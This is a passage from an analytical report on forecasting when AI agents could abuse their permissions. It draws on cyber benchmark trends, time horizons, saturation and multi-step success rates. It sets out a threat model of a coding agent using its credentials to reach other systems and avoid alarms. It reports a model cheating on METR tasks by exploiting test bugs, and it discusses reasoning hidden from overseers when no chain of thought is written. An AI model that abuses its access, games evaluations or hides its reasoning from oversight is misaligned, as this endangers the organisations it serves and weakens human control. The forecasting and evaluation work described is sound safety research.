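The dates span 16 months, although every calculation uses the same starting model and target. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the date between March and November 2027. The other two dates fall outside that range. The interval accounts for random variation in the tasks and attempts, but not for the forecaster's choice of 2023 as the first year.

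The task suite also affects the slope. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's older suite of 170 tasks and is 131 days with the new one. Under the new suite, METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the line steeper. METR considers the new suite an improvement, but says that its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend.

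AISI fitted its own curve to METR's 80% horizons, using models from late 2024 onwards, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days. That is much longer than the 89 days METR found for 50% horizons since 2024, even though METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. The gap is a reason to record the reliability level and the list of models with any doubling time.

The doubling time in independent cyber data also depends on the starting year. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons for science questions, mathematics contests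 and software doubling every two to six months. A recent acceleration, or at least a fast recent pace, is therefore not limited to METR's own software tasks.

The recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and that this expansion must slow once the training uses a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

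METR's investigation of Anthropic supports the opposite expectation. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was Anthropic's version of a capability index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and this contribution was growing.

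These arguments matter more for distant targets than for near ones. If a target is one or two doublings away, the pace of the past two years is the natural guide, since training methods have little time to change. If it is four or five doublings away, progress could slow down or speed up further before then. The forecaster should then give the date projected from each of several past periods, because an average would hide how much they disagree.

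### Forecasting a percentage score

Many tests report only the share of tasks that a model solves. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast such scores for the best models available at a given time. The simplest predicts the score y directly from the release date x:

y = σ(a·x + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

The function σ is a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that METR also uses. METR applies it to one model across tasks of different lengths, while Pimpale and colleagues apply it to one benchmark across models of different ability. A sigmoid suits a percentage because it stays between 0 and 1, whereas a straight line would eventually predict scores above 100%. It also matches how benchmark scores usually rise. Weak models solve almost nothing, scores then climb quickly, and progress slows when only the hardest tasks are left.

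The better-performing methods take two steps. They first predict a general measure of capability, z, from the release date, and then predict the benchmark score from that measure:

z = c·x + d

y = σ(g·z + k)

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. They fitted the sigmoid to all models, assuming that capability translates into benchmark scores in the same way for weak and strong models. Substituting one equation into the other gives another sigmoid in x, so the two-step forecast has the same shape as the direct one. The two-step method's advantage is that it can use data from every model with a score, while the direct method has only a handful of frontier scores on one benchmark.

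They tried two capability measures. One was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer. An Elo rating has no ceiling, which makes a straight line plausible, but it is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

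They compared the methods with a backtest, which fits a method to older data and checks its predictions against later data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the two oldest groups to predict the third, and then to the three oldest to predict the last. The table gives the average error for frontier models across six benchmarks. This is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. An error of 0.095 means a typical miss of about 9.5 percentage points.

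| Starting from | Direct | Through Elo | Through the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

Using an intermediate measure improved forecasts from the release date, but using Elo made forecasts from training compute much worse. The principal component gave the smallest error overall. Pimpale and colleagues still used Elo for their forecasts of agents, because almost every public frontier model had an Elo rating and many lacked the full set of benchmark scores.

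To read off a date, the forecaster runs the equations backwards. For a target score y*, the date is

x* = (ln(y* / (1 − y*)) − k − g·d) / (g·c)

Because of the logarithm in this formula, each additional percentage point takes longer to gain as the score approaches 100%. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents with the best publicly known tools and prompts would score 66% on *Cybench* in January 2026, and their best guess for 90% was December 2026. At roughly the pace these two figures imply, going from 50% to 55% would take about six weeks, but going from 90% to 95% would take more than five months. A small change to a high threshold can therefore move the forecast date by months.

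The uncertainty is correspondingly large. The 95% interval for reaching 90% on *Cybench* ran from April 2026 to April 2029. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the interval for matching the human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Both intervals extended much further after the forecast date than before it, so the latest plausible dates were less certain than the earliest.

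The backtest also gives less assurance about such dates than its small errors suggest. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence about performance over longer ones. The six benchmarks tested skills such as mathematics, answering science questions and following instructions, while the forecasts concerned agents that act over many steps. Almost all the models also predated the shift to reasoning models, which use more computing power to work through a problem before answering. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this shift might make their forecasts too conservative.

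Under METR's equation, time horizons and percentage scores measure the same progress. If h grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line over time, as z does. A model's chance of completing tasks of a fixed length then follows a sigmoid over time, provided that β stays the same from model to model. With GPT-5's β of 0.84, the horizon must double about 7.5 times for that chance to rise from 10% to 90%, which takes about 22 months at 89 days per doubling. On a smooth trend, models would therefore succeed occasionally at a given kind of abuse more than a year before they succeeded reliably.

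### A worked example from AISI's cyber tests

AISI's cyber series is an example of a trend that is not smooth. The starting point is AISI's estimate of an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. AISI fixes its token limit at 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time.

Suppose the forecaster wants to know when the 80% horizon will reach eight hours. That length is within the earlier estimate for moving from an ordinary account to another system, though at a stricter reliability. Eight hours is 480 minutes, or 30 times the current horizon, so reaching it takes log2(30), or about 4.9, doublings.

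In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. At that pace, 4.9 doublings take 39 months, which puts the date around the start of 2029. In February 2026, after new evidence and analysis, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At that pace, the 4.9 doublings take 23 months, which puts the date around September 2027, well over a year earlier.

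AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out a single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, the eight-hour target would be reached between about June and October 2027. By the usual standards of such checks, the estimate looked robust.

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, under the same token limit. That was 16 months earlier than the February estimate's date and more than two and a half years earlier than the November estimate's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI later counted these two models' results among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

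Success on six tasks is not enough to establish an eight-hour horizon, which would imply a doubling time of about seven weeks since Sonnet 4.5. Models often pass or fail a given task consistently, so repeated attempts at the same six tasks add little information about others of that length. A model that could reliably solve only 80% of eight-hour tasks would still have about a one-in-four chance of being able to solve six chosen at random. At 61%, the chance would be about one in twenty.

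The error could also be in the other direction. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so its suite can't show at what length Mythos Preview would start to fail. AISI had few human times for the six long tasks, so their stated lengths may also be wrong. The result clearly shows that the February trend was too slow for this model, but not by how much.

AISI describes its exponential as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and it leaves open whether the two new models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its check on single models could only test how well the curve described existing models. Every version of the fit assumed a steady pace, so none could allow for a jump.

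A forecast of 2029 would have been far too late for the company with the coding agent. The company could have reduced the risk of such an error by recalculating after each major release and allowing some probability of a larger jump than past doubling times would predict. It could also have waited to rely on the agent's inability to abuse its permissions until a test had confirmed that inability for the model in use.

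The token limit affects the date too. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The difference is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the doubling time Lyptus measured. AISI's fixed token limit keeps gains from extra tokens from being mistaken for a better model, but an agent allowed more tokens would reach the eight-hour mark earlier than AISI's curve suggests.

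### Measurements since then

AISI's more recent headline results come from its cyber ranges. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that the National Cyber Security Centre called two OpenAI models' solving of the Zero Energy range "a significant step up in cyber capability". These results add to the impression of rapid progress, but they do not change the estimated doubling time because AISI leaves its ranges out of its time-horizon estimates. When it published the cyber series, it had only two ranges, too few to fit a curve.

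METR returned to time horizons on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of public models. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing the news outlet The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week.

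That allows a check of the three doubling times in METR's January estimates. A 40-hour week is 2.9 doublings above Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. With a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in August 2026. With 131 days it would have done so in December 2026, and with 196 days in June 2027. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the shortest doubling time came closest. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then and "about a working week" is not a precise measurement.

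The new evaluations also limit what the trend applies to. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially at some work that a computer can check, but they remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The fast trend is therefore a reasonable guide to when agents could retrieve a protected file. Deciding over several weeks which actions a security team would notice depends much more on judgement, so a date for that ability from the same curve could be far too early.

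## When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test can show whether an agent can do the hardest task in it, but not whether the agent could do harder ones. This hardly matters for forecasting abuse of data within an agent's reach, because the threshold for that is a task of a few minutes and every suite has longer ones. It matters a great deal for an operation lasting weeks, since in the spring of 2026 METR trusted its suite only for tasks of up to 16 hours. A forecast date for such an operation depends on the models near the top of the scale, where tests give the least information.

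### What a ceiling does to the fit

Suppose two models have 50% horizons of 40 and 80 hours. Under METR's equation with a β of 1, the weaker model solves 83% of eight-hour tasks and the stronger one 91%. On a suite with six such tasks, the expected difference is less than half a task. The gap is even smaller on one-hour tasks, where the models solve 98% and 99%. The two sets of results would usually look alike, so a forecaster would see no progress.

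The fitted horizon also loses its upper limit. If a model passes every task, a longer horizon always fits its results better, so there is no best value. A few failures make a best value possible, but it depends heavily on those failures. METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the tasks, and a resample that leaves out the failed long tasks gives an extremely long horizon.

Adding long tasks to a test helps reduce the uncertainty in its estimates. When METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 21 hours to 12, although the estimate itself rose slightly. AISI has only six tasks that long, and the upper limits on its estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are very high.

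The forecaster then has to decide how to treat a model that is too capable for the test to measure. Leaving it out means fitting the trend to older models only. Entering the test's ceiling as the model's horizon flattens the curve, which looks like a slowdown. A better option is to record the horizon as "at least 16 hours", which statisticians call a censored observation. This can rule out trends that are too slow, but it can't show how fast the true trend is.

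### Tests that every model fails

A test can also be too hard. If every model scores zero, the forecaster has no trend to extend and can't tell a model that nearly succeeded from one that never came close. Zero successes in ten attempts also isn't strong evidence that an agent can't do the task, because an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt will fail all ten about 35% of the time.

Scores on a hard test can stay at zero and then rise abruptly. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes results from CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack scenarios built by the security company Irregular. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. On AISI's second cyber range, "Cooling Tower", the newer version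 of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Until a model first succeeded on either test, the zero scores gave almost no indication of when that would happen.

Testers can still measure a trend by giving credit for partial progress. Zhang and colleagues added the guiding questions to *Cybench* because most of the tasks were beyond the agents of 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10% of the tasks without guidance but had the highest average score on the questions, at 46.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks without guidance, 17.5%, and scored 43.9% on the questions. AISI similarly counts how many steps of a cyber range an agent completes.

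Partial credit shows progress before any model completes a whole task, but not when the first full success will come. A model can score highest on individual steps and still trail others on whole tasks, as o1-preview did. If no model can complete one required step, the full-success rate stays at zero however high the average partial score rises.

### *Cybench* from 2024 to 2026

*Cybench* went from too hard for most purposes to too easy in about eighteen months. When Zhang and colleagues published it in August 2024, they intended it to stay relevant "for years to come". They had good reason to expect that, because the fastest human team on the hardest task took 136 times as long as the fastest team on the hardest task that any agent solved without guidance.

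| Model | Date of result | Success in one attempt | Tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | August 2024 | 17.5% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 60% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 82% (later 79%) | 39 (later 37) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% | 37 |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Zhang and colleagues allowed their agents 15 actions per task and kept only the last three steps in memory. Anthropic gave its models several terminals at once and a set of professional security tools. Some of the rise from 17.5% to 60% therefore reflects better elicitation.

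Anthropic has published two scores for Opus 4.5. Its *System Card* (2025) for that model reports 82% on 39 of the 40 tasks, while its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports 79% for the older model on 37 tasks. Dropping two more tasks can't explain the whole difference, because even if Opus 4.5 had solved both of them every time, its average on the other 37 would still be about 81%. Anthropic presumably also reran the model or changed the selection in some other way. The three-point difference affects the slope. The odds of success rise 3.5-fold between 79% and 93%, but 2.9-fold between 82% and 93%.

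Opus 4.6 solved every *Cybench* task at least once in 30 attempts. The missing 7% therefore comes from occasional failures on tasks the model can solve, and the benchmark has no tasks beyond its ability. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated and concluded that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress in cyber capability. Its internal testing also showed abilities that the benchmarks did not capture, including some it had expected only later.

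Anthropic went further and called all its cyber evaluations saturated. This is slightly too strong, since Opus 4.6 had left four of 49 puzzles unsolved across five categories. But four puzzles are too few to support a trend, so the set is about as little use to a forecaster as a saturated one.

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were also running out of hard tasks. It had set cutoff scores, and if a model scored below them, Anthropic could rule out that it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored above most of the cutoffs, and Anthropic discontinued one of the two test suites. It then relied mainly on its staff's impressions. In a survey of 16 employees, 11 thought that even three months of work on better tools would probably not enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher in their field. Three thought that it probably would, and two thought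 that the model could already do so. Anthropic went back to those five, and each turned out to have had an easier or different threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It describes no follow-up with the other 11.

The conclusion that Opus 4.6 fell short may well be right, but a forecaster can extrapolate little from a survey like this. Anthropic expects such assessments to become much more ambiguous.

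### Ceilings below 100%

A model can reach a test's real ceiling with a score well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI had to estimate such ceilings for two large cyber benchmarks.

In ExploitGym, a model receives descriptions of 898 real software flaws and must turn each into a working exploit of a particular kind. The benchmark's creators did not check beforehand that every flaw allowed this. They later estimated that 60% to 70% do, so Epoch set the maximum possible score at 65%, or about 584 flaws. Epoch's results hardly changed with any maximum of 50% or more.

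In a forecast of the raw score, the ceiling matters a great deal. The S-shaped curve from the previous section needs one more term, the ceiling L:

y = L × σ(a·x + b)

Suppose only 65% of the tasks on such a test have solutions, and the best score is 26% one year and 52% the next. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% would predict an impossible 77% for the third year. With the correct ceiling of 65%, the prediction would be 62%. When the score levels off near 62%, the forecaster who assumed 100% may conclude that the models have stalled, although they have merely run out of solvable tasks.

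CyberGym has a subtler fault. Each of its 1,507 tasks describes a past flaw in a program, which the model has to crash. A crash counts only if repairing the described flaw prevents it. Epoch found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, and set the ceiling at 95%. Epoch suspects that the true ceiling is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that the model has to use only the described flaw. According to Anthropic, leading models crash the program at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts, so many of the recorded failures may be crashes caused by a different flaw.

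That would explain how Anthropic could call CyberGym saturated when Opus 4.6 had scored only 66%. A forecaster who took the 66% at face value would think a third of the skill was still missing. The more generous count is often the relevant one for abuse, since an agent trying to crash a program can use any flaw that works.

### Three horizons for one model

Time horizons have no upper limit, but the hardest tasks in a suite limit how long a horizon it can measure. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the suite it had introduced in January as "nearly saturated".

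In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on this suite and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR also calculated a third horizon, besides the two given earlier, by discarding the attempts in which it detected cheating.

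| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The shortage of long tasks is also why the scoring rule matters so much. When only a few failures lower the curve, relabelling some of them can remove most of the evidence that the model has a limit.

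METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but a forecaster can't count the assessment as new evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to reach it.

### Longer tasks and fixed budgets

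Adding harder tasks helps only for a while. If the best horizon doubles every four months, tasks four times as long as that horizon will stay ahead for eight months. Building them can take much of that time; AISI worked on Zero Energy for five months. Changing the tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time. In the January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or a task was easy to cheat on.

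Testers can also make a task harder without making it longer. AISI, for example, plans to add active defences to its cyber ranges. Adding defences is more useful for forecasting abuse than adding length, because it tests one of the threshold conditions that existing suites leave out.

Another remedy is to restrict the models. AISI does this with a deliberately simple agent program and a token cap, and it could not calculate a horizon without the cap. But AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so the cap reduces performance more with each generation and makes the horizon rise more slowly than it would without a cap.

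Capping the budget also helps only temporarily, since Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest tasks despite the cap. AISI could lower the cap further, but the results would be even less informative about a deployed agent, whose budget depends on its owner.

### Linking old tests to new ones

A forecaster can also keep the old tests and join them to harder ones through a capability index. In its usual form, an index assigns each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumes that

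score = σ(s × (C − D))

where s determines how quickly scores on that test rise with ability. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The invented example below sets s to 1 and the old test's difficulty to zero.

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 95% | 50% | 2.9 |
| C | 99% | 88% | 4.9 |

Models B and C score only four points apart on the old test. Model A took both tests, and its two scores show how much harder the new one is, so we can put both tests on one scale. On that scale, C's score on the new test puts it well ahead of B. We can extend the trend past the old test's ceiling and still keep the early models, provided that some models have taken both tests and scored well away from 0% and 100%.

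Epoch AI linked about fifteen cyber benchmarks in this way, from simple exercises in writing commands to ExploitGym. The index helped settle a dispute about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. The two had looked alike on several older tests because both scored near the maximum, but newer tests showed a large gap in exploit development. Some of the comparisons had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

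An index still depends on the tests in it. Epoch left out one set of Anthropic's results partly because nobody knew the highest achievable score, which the calculation requires. It also found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so its index mostly measures the ability to exploit flaws already described. Linking the tests therefore can't make up for the lack of a hard test of vulnerability discovery when forecasting that skill.

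The index's scale has no practical meaning, so a threshold such as "copy the database in one attempt with 80% reliability" doesn't correspond to any particular value. Epoch's data also mix tests that allow one attempt with tests that count any success in 8, 12 or 16 attempts. A forecaster therefore has to convert the index into an expected score on one suitable test before estimating a date.

### Scores for tests that nobody has built

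The boldest remedy is to assume how a model would have done on harder tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis from September 2026, does this for solving problems without a chain of thought (CoT), a skill that few suites measure. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model usually writes out before it answers. Overseers can read that reasoning, so it is useful to know how long a problem a model can solve without it.

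The main estimate used 31 sets of short-answer questions, and six more sets required longer answers. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, while the older GPT-5.5 reached that score on four. The usual fit to the 31 short-answer sets gave Astra a 50% horizon of 150 minutes, with a confidence interval that had a lower limit of 13 minutes and no upper limit.

The analysis then added ten imaginary sets of 500 questions each, on problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every one wrong. The estimate fell from 150 minutes to about 19, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

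A reader objected that the fitted curve did not predict zeros on those problems, and asked what other evidence there was for the zeros. The reply was that the curve is uninformative when a model has saturated so many tests, and that Astra already did badly on some much shorter problems, such as sudoku. A suite with more long problems would probably have included some that Astra could not solve at all.

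A score of zero is very plausible for problems that take 96 hours, but much less so for those that take two, because the original fit put Astra's success rate on two-hour problems at about half. Assuming zero therefore partly determines the result. It also makes the result look more precise than it is, because the calculation treats 5,000 imaginary failures as real observations.

In a check of these choices, the number of imaginary sets mattered more than the length of their problems. The figures from this check are medians across resamples and differ slightly from the estimates above. With ten sets, lengthening the shortest problems from 1 hour to 32 hours raised the horizon from 18 minutes to 36 minutes. With the shortest problems fixed at two hours, increasing the number of sets from one to 20 lowered the horizon from 66 minutes to 16 minutes. The analysis used ten sets only to balance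 the ten that Astra had saturated.

The 80% horizon changed little, rising from 60 seconds to about 90 when the imaginary failures were added, because they made the curve steeper. A lack of long tasks matters less to a forecaster who needs 80% reliability, since real results on shorter tasks largely determine that part of the curve.

Leaving out the saturated sets instead gave a 50% horizon of 9.2 minutes. This is probably too low because it excludes the problems Astra solved best. The final estimate in the analysis was 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. AISI had arrived at 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

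These figures are good enough to check a forecast from *Think Fast*, the earlier study that introduced the question sets. Using models released up to April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median forecast that the horizon without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and projected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even at the estimate of 9.2 minutes, Astra passed 7 minutes more than a year early. If the true figure is nearer 30 minutes, the forecast was more than three years too slow. The existing questions can't show which figure is closer, because Astra has already solved too many of them.

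## Combining skills that advance at different speeds

Even with a good test for every skill, a forecaster would have to combine several trends into one date. To get into a system its credentials do not cover, the coding agent with production access would have to explore the network, find a weakness, exploit it, avoid setting off alarms and keep track of what it had tried. Each skill has its own score, and the scores rise at different speeds.

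### Multiplying the steps

The simplest way to combine the scores assumes that the agent must succeed at every step and that success at one step has no bearing on the next. The chance P of completing the whole act is then the product of the chances of the n steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Four skills at 0.9 and one at 0.3 give P = 0.20. If the weak skill improves to 0.9, P rises to 0.59. If the four strong skills become perfect while the weak one stays at 0.3, P reaches only 0.30.

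The weak skill also accounts for most of the growth in P. If each p follows the S-shaped curve used earlier for benchmark scores, with steepness s, the proportional growth rate of P is the sum of s × (1 − p) over all steps. If s is the same for every skill, the skill at 0.3 contributes 0.7s, almost two-thirds of the total, and the other four contribute 0.1s each.

Long chains make the effect more extreme. The table uses 32 equally hard steps, the same number as in AISI's range "The Last Ones". The months are calculated assuming that the success rate on each step improves as METR's curve for GPT-5 implies, with a time horizon that doubles every 89 days.

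| Success at each step | Months since 50% | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | under one in a billion |
| 80% | 7 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 11 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 20 | 52% |
| 99% | 23 | 72% |

During the first 11 months, the agent goes from failing half its steps to failing one in ten. An evaluator who then ran the whole chain ten times would probably still see no successes. Over the next eight or nine months, the success rate per step rises only from 90% to 98%, but success over the whole chain rises from 3% to 52%. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore produce a sudden jump in success on the full task.

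### The debate on emergent abilities

Researchers argued about similar jumps in the early 2020s. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method often created the jump. If only a fully correct five-digit answer counts, a model's chance of success is the product of its chances of getting each digit right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores about 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%, even if single-digit accuracy rose steadily in between.

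In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) added evidence that forecasters can predict some of these jumps. They used about 100 public models, which gave them far more data points than studies of a single model family. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could fit using only small models.

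A jump in an all-or-nothing score still matters for abuse, even if a metric that gives partial credit shows more gradual progress. An agent that completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to copy a database has not copied it, so the all-or-nothing score is usually the right one to use for the threshold.

### What the product leaves out

Step scores alone can't show whether the steps are independent. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of 32 steps 90% of the time. Multiplying those rates, which assumes independence, gives about a 3% chance of completing the chain, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It would be 90% if the failures all fell in the same runs, perhaps because the agent either understands a particular network or doesn't, and 0% if every run had at least one failure.

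There are reasons to expect failures to cluster. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks suggest that a score of 90% on a step may mean that an agent can do it easily on nine networks in ten and not at all on the tenth. Skill at one step can also improve performance on another. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms when searching for flaws, partly because it was so good at building exploits, and a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real. Multiplying its scores for discovery and exploit development would treat the two skills as more independent than they are.

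Errors that build on each other have the opposite effect. Irregular's paper introducing the *CyScenarioBench* benchmark describes models that write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to put such tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular argues that tests of single tasks hide these failures and therefore underestimate the risk. Taken alone, though, hidden failures would make such tests overestimate what a model can do, because a model could score high on every part and still be unable to complete the chain.

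Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes one try per step and a single route. If the agent can try each step twice without being noticed, and the tries are independent, a 0.9 chance of success per step becomes 0.99, and the chance of completing the chain rises from 3% to 72%. Two independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. According to Help Net Security, on Zero Energy, which had no planted route, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

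Permissions change the calculation most directly, because they remove steps. If credentials let the agent skip 20 of the 32 steps, a 90% success rate on each of the other 12 gives an overall success rate of 28% instead of 3%. In the five-skill example, a credential that makes the weak skill unnecessary raises P from 0.20 to 0.66, slightly more than improving that skill to 0.9 would.

In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router accidentally let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", though the models still had no login credentials. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt. AISI plans to test starting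 positions both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the misconfiguration helped. A deployed agent with valid credentials would start with more access than the models had in this test.

### The case for one general ability

A forecaster may not need to track the skills separately if they all depend on one general ability. Ruan and colleagues compared 77 models on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other subjects. The first principal component, which reflected general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models. The second reflected mostly reasoning and the third mostly programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

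Ruan and colleagues also used these simple scores to predict how well models worked as agents. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's results on agent benchmarks, and they found that programming ability mattered most.

If a single general ability underlies all the skills an agent needs to abuse its permissions, one index could predict when each skill will arrive. Harder skills would still arrive later, but the order would be the same for every developer's models, and a forecaster could use the index's trend to estimate when the last one would arrive.

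The 80% figure supports this less than it seems to. The 77 models included small and large versions from the same families, so their general ability varied widely. A forecaster of abuse cares about the leading models, which are much closer in ability. If the standard deviation of their general ability were a third as large, and all other differences stayed the same, the general component would explain about 31% of the variation. The benchmarks also included no cyber tests. How much a single factor explains depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues cite one earlier analysis in which one factor explained 85% of performance and another in which it took three factors to explain 82%.

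### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The leading models of 2026 show uneven cyber skills. On Epoch AI's cyber index, which mostly measures exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models also beat the trend in AISI's cyber time horizons.

Progress in vulnerability discovery is harder to judge. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The rise may not reflect a leap in ability, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing.

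The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. One thoroughly searched project isn't conclusive evidence, but Epoch reasonably concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

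The gap between finding and exploiting is clearer in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, a model must find a flaw in open-source software, without clues to any particular one, and then exploit it. ExploitBench supplies the flaw and measures how many of 16 stages towards full control the model reaches. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in the browser and must produce a working exploit.

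| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: average stages reached, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

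On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 almost matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but produces fewer than a third as many complete exploits. Anthropic interprets the Firefox results the same way, but that test is weaker evidence about discovery because the testers supplied the crashes.

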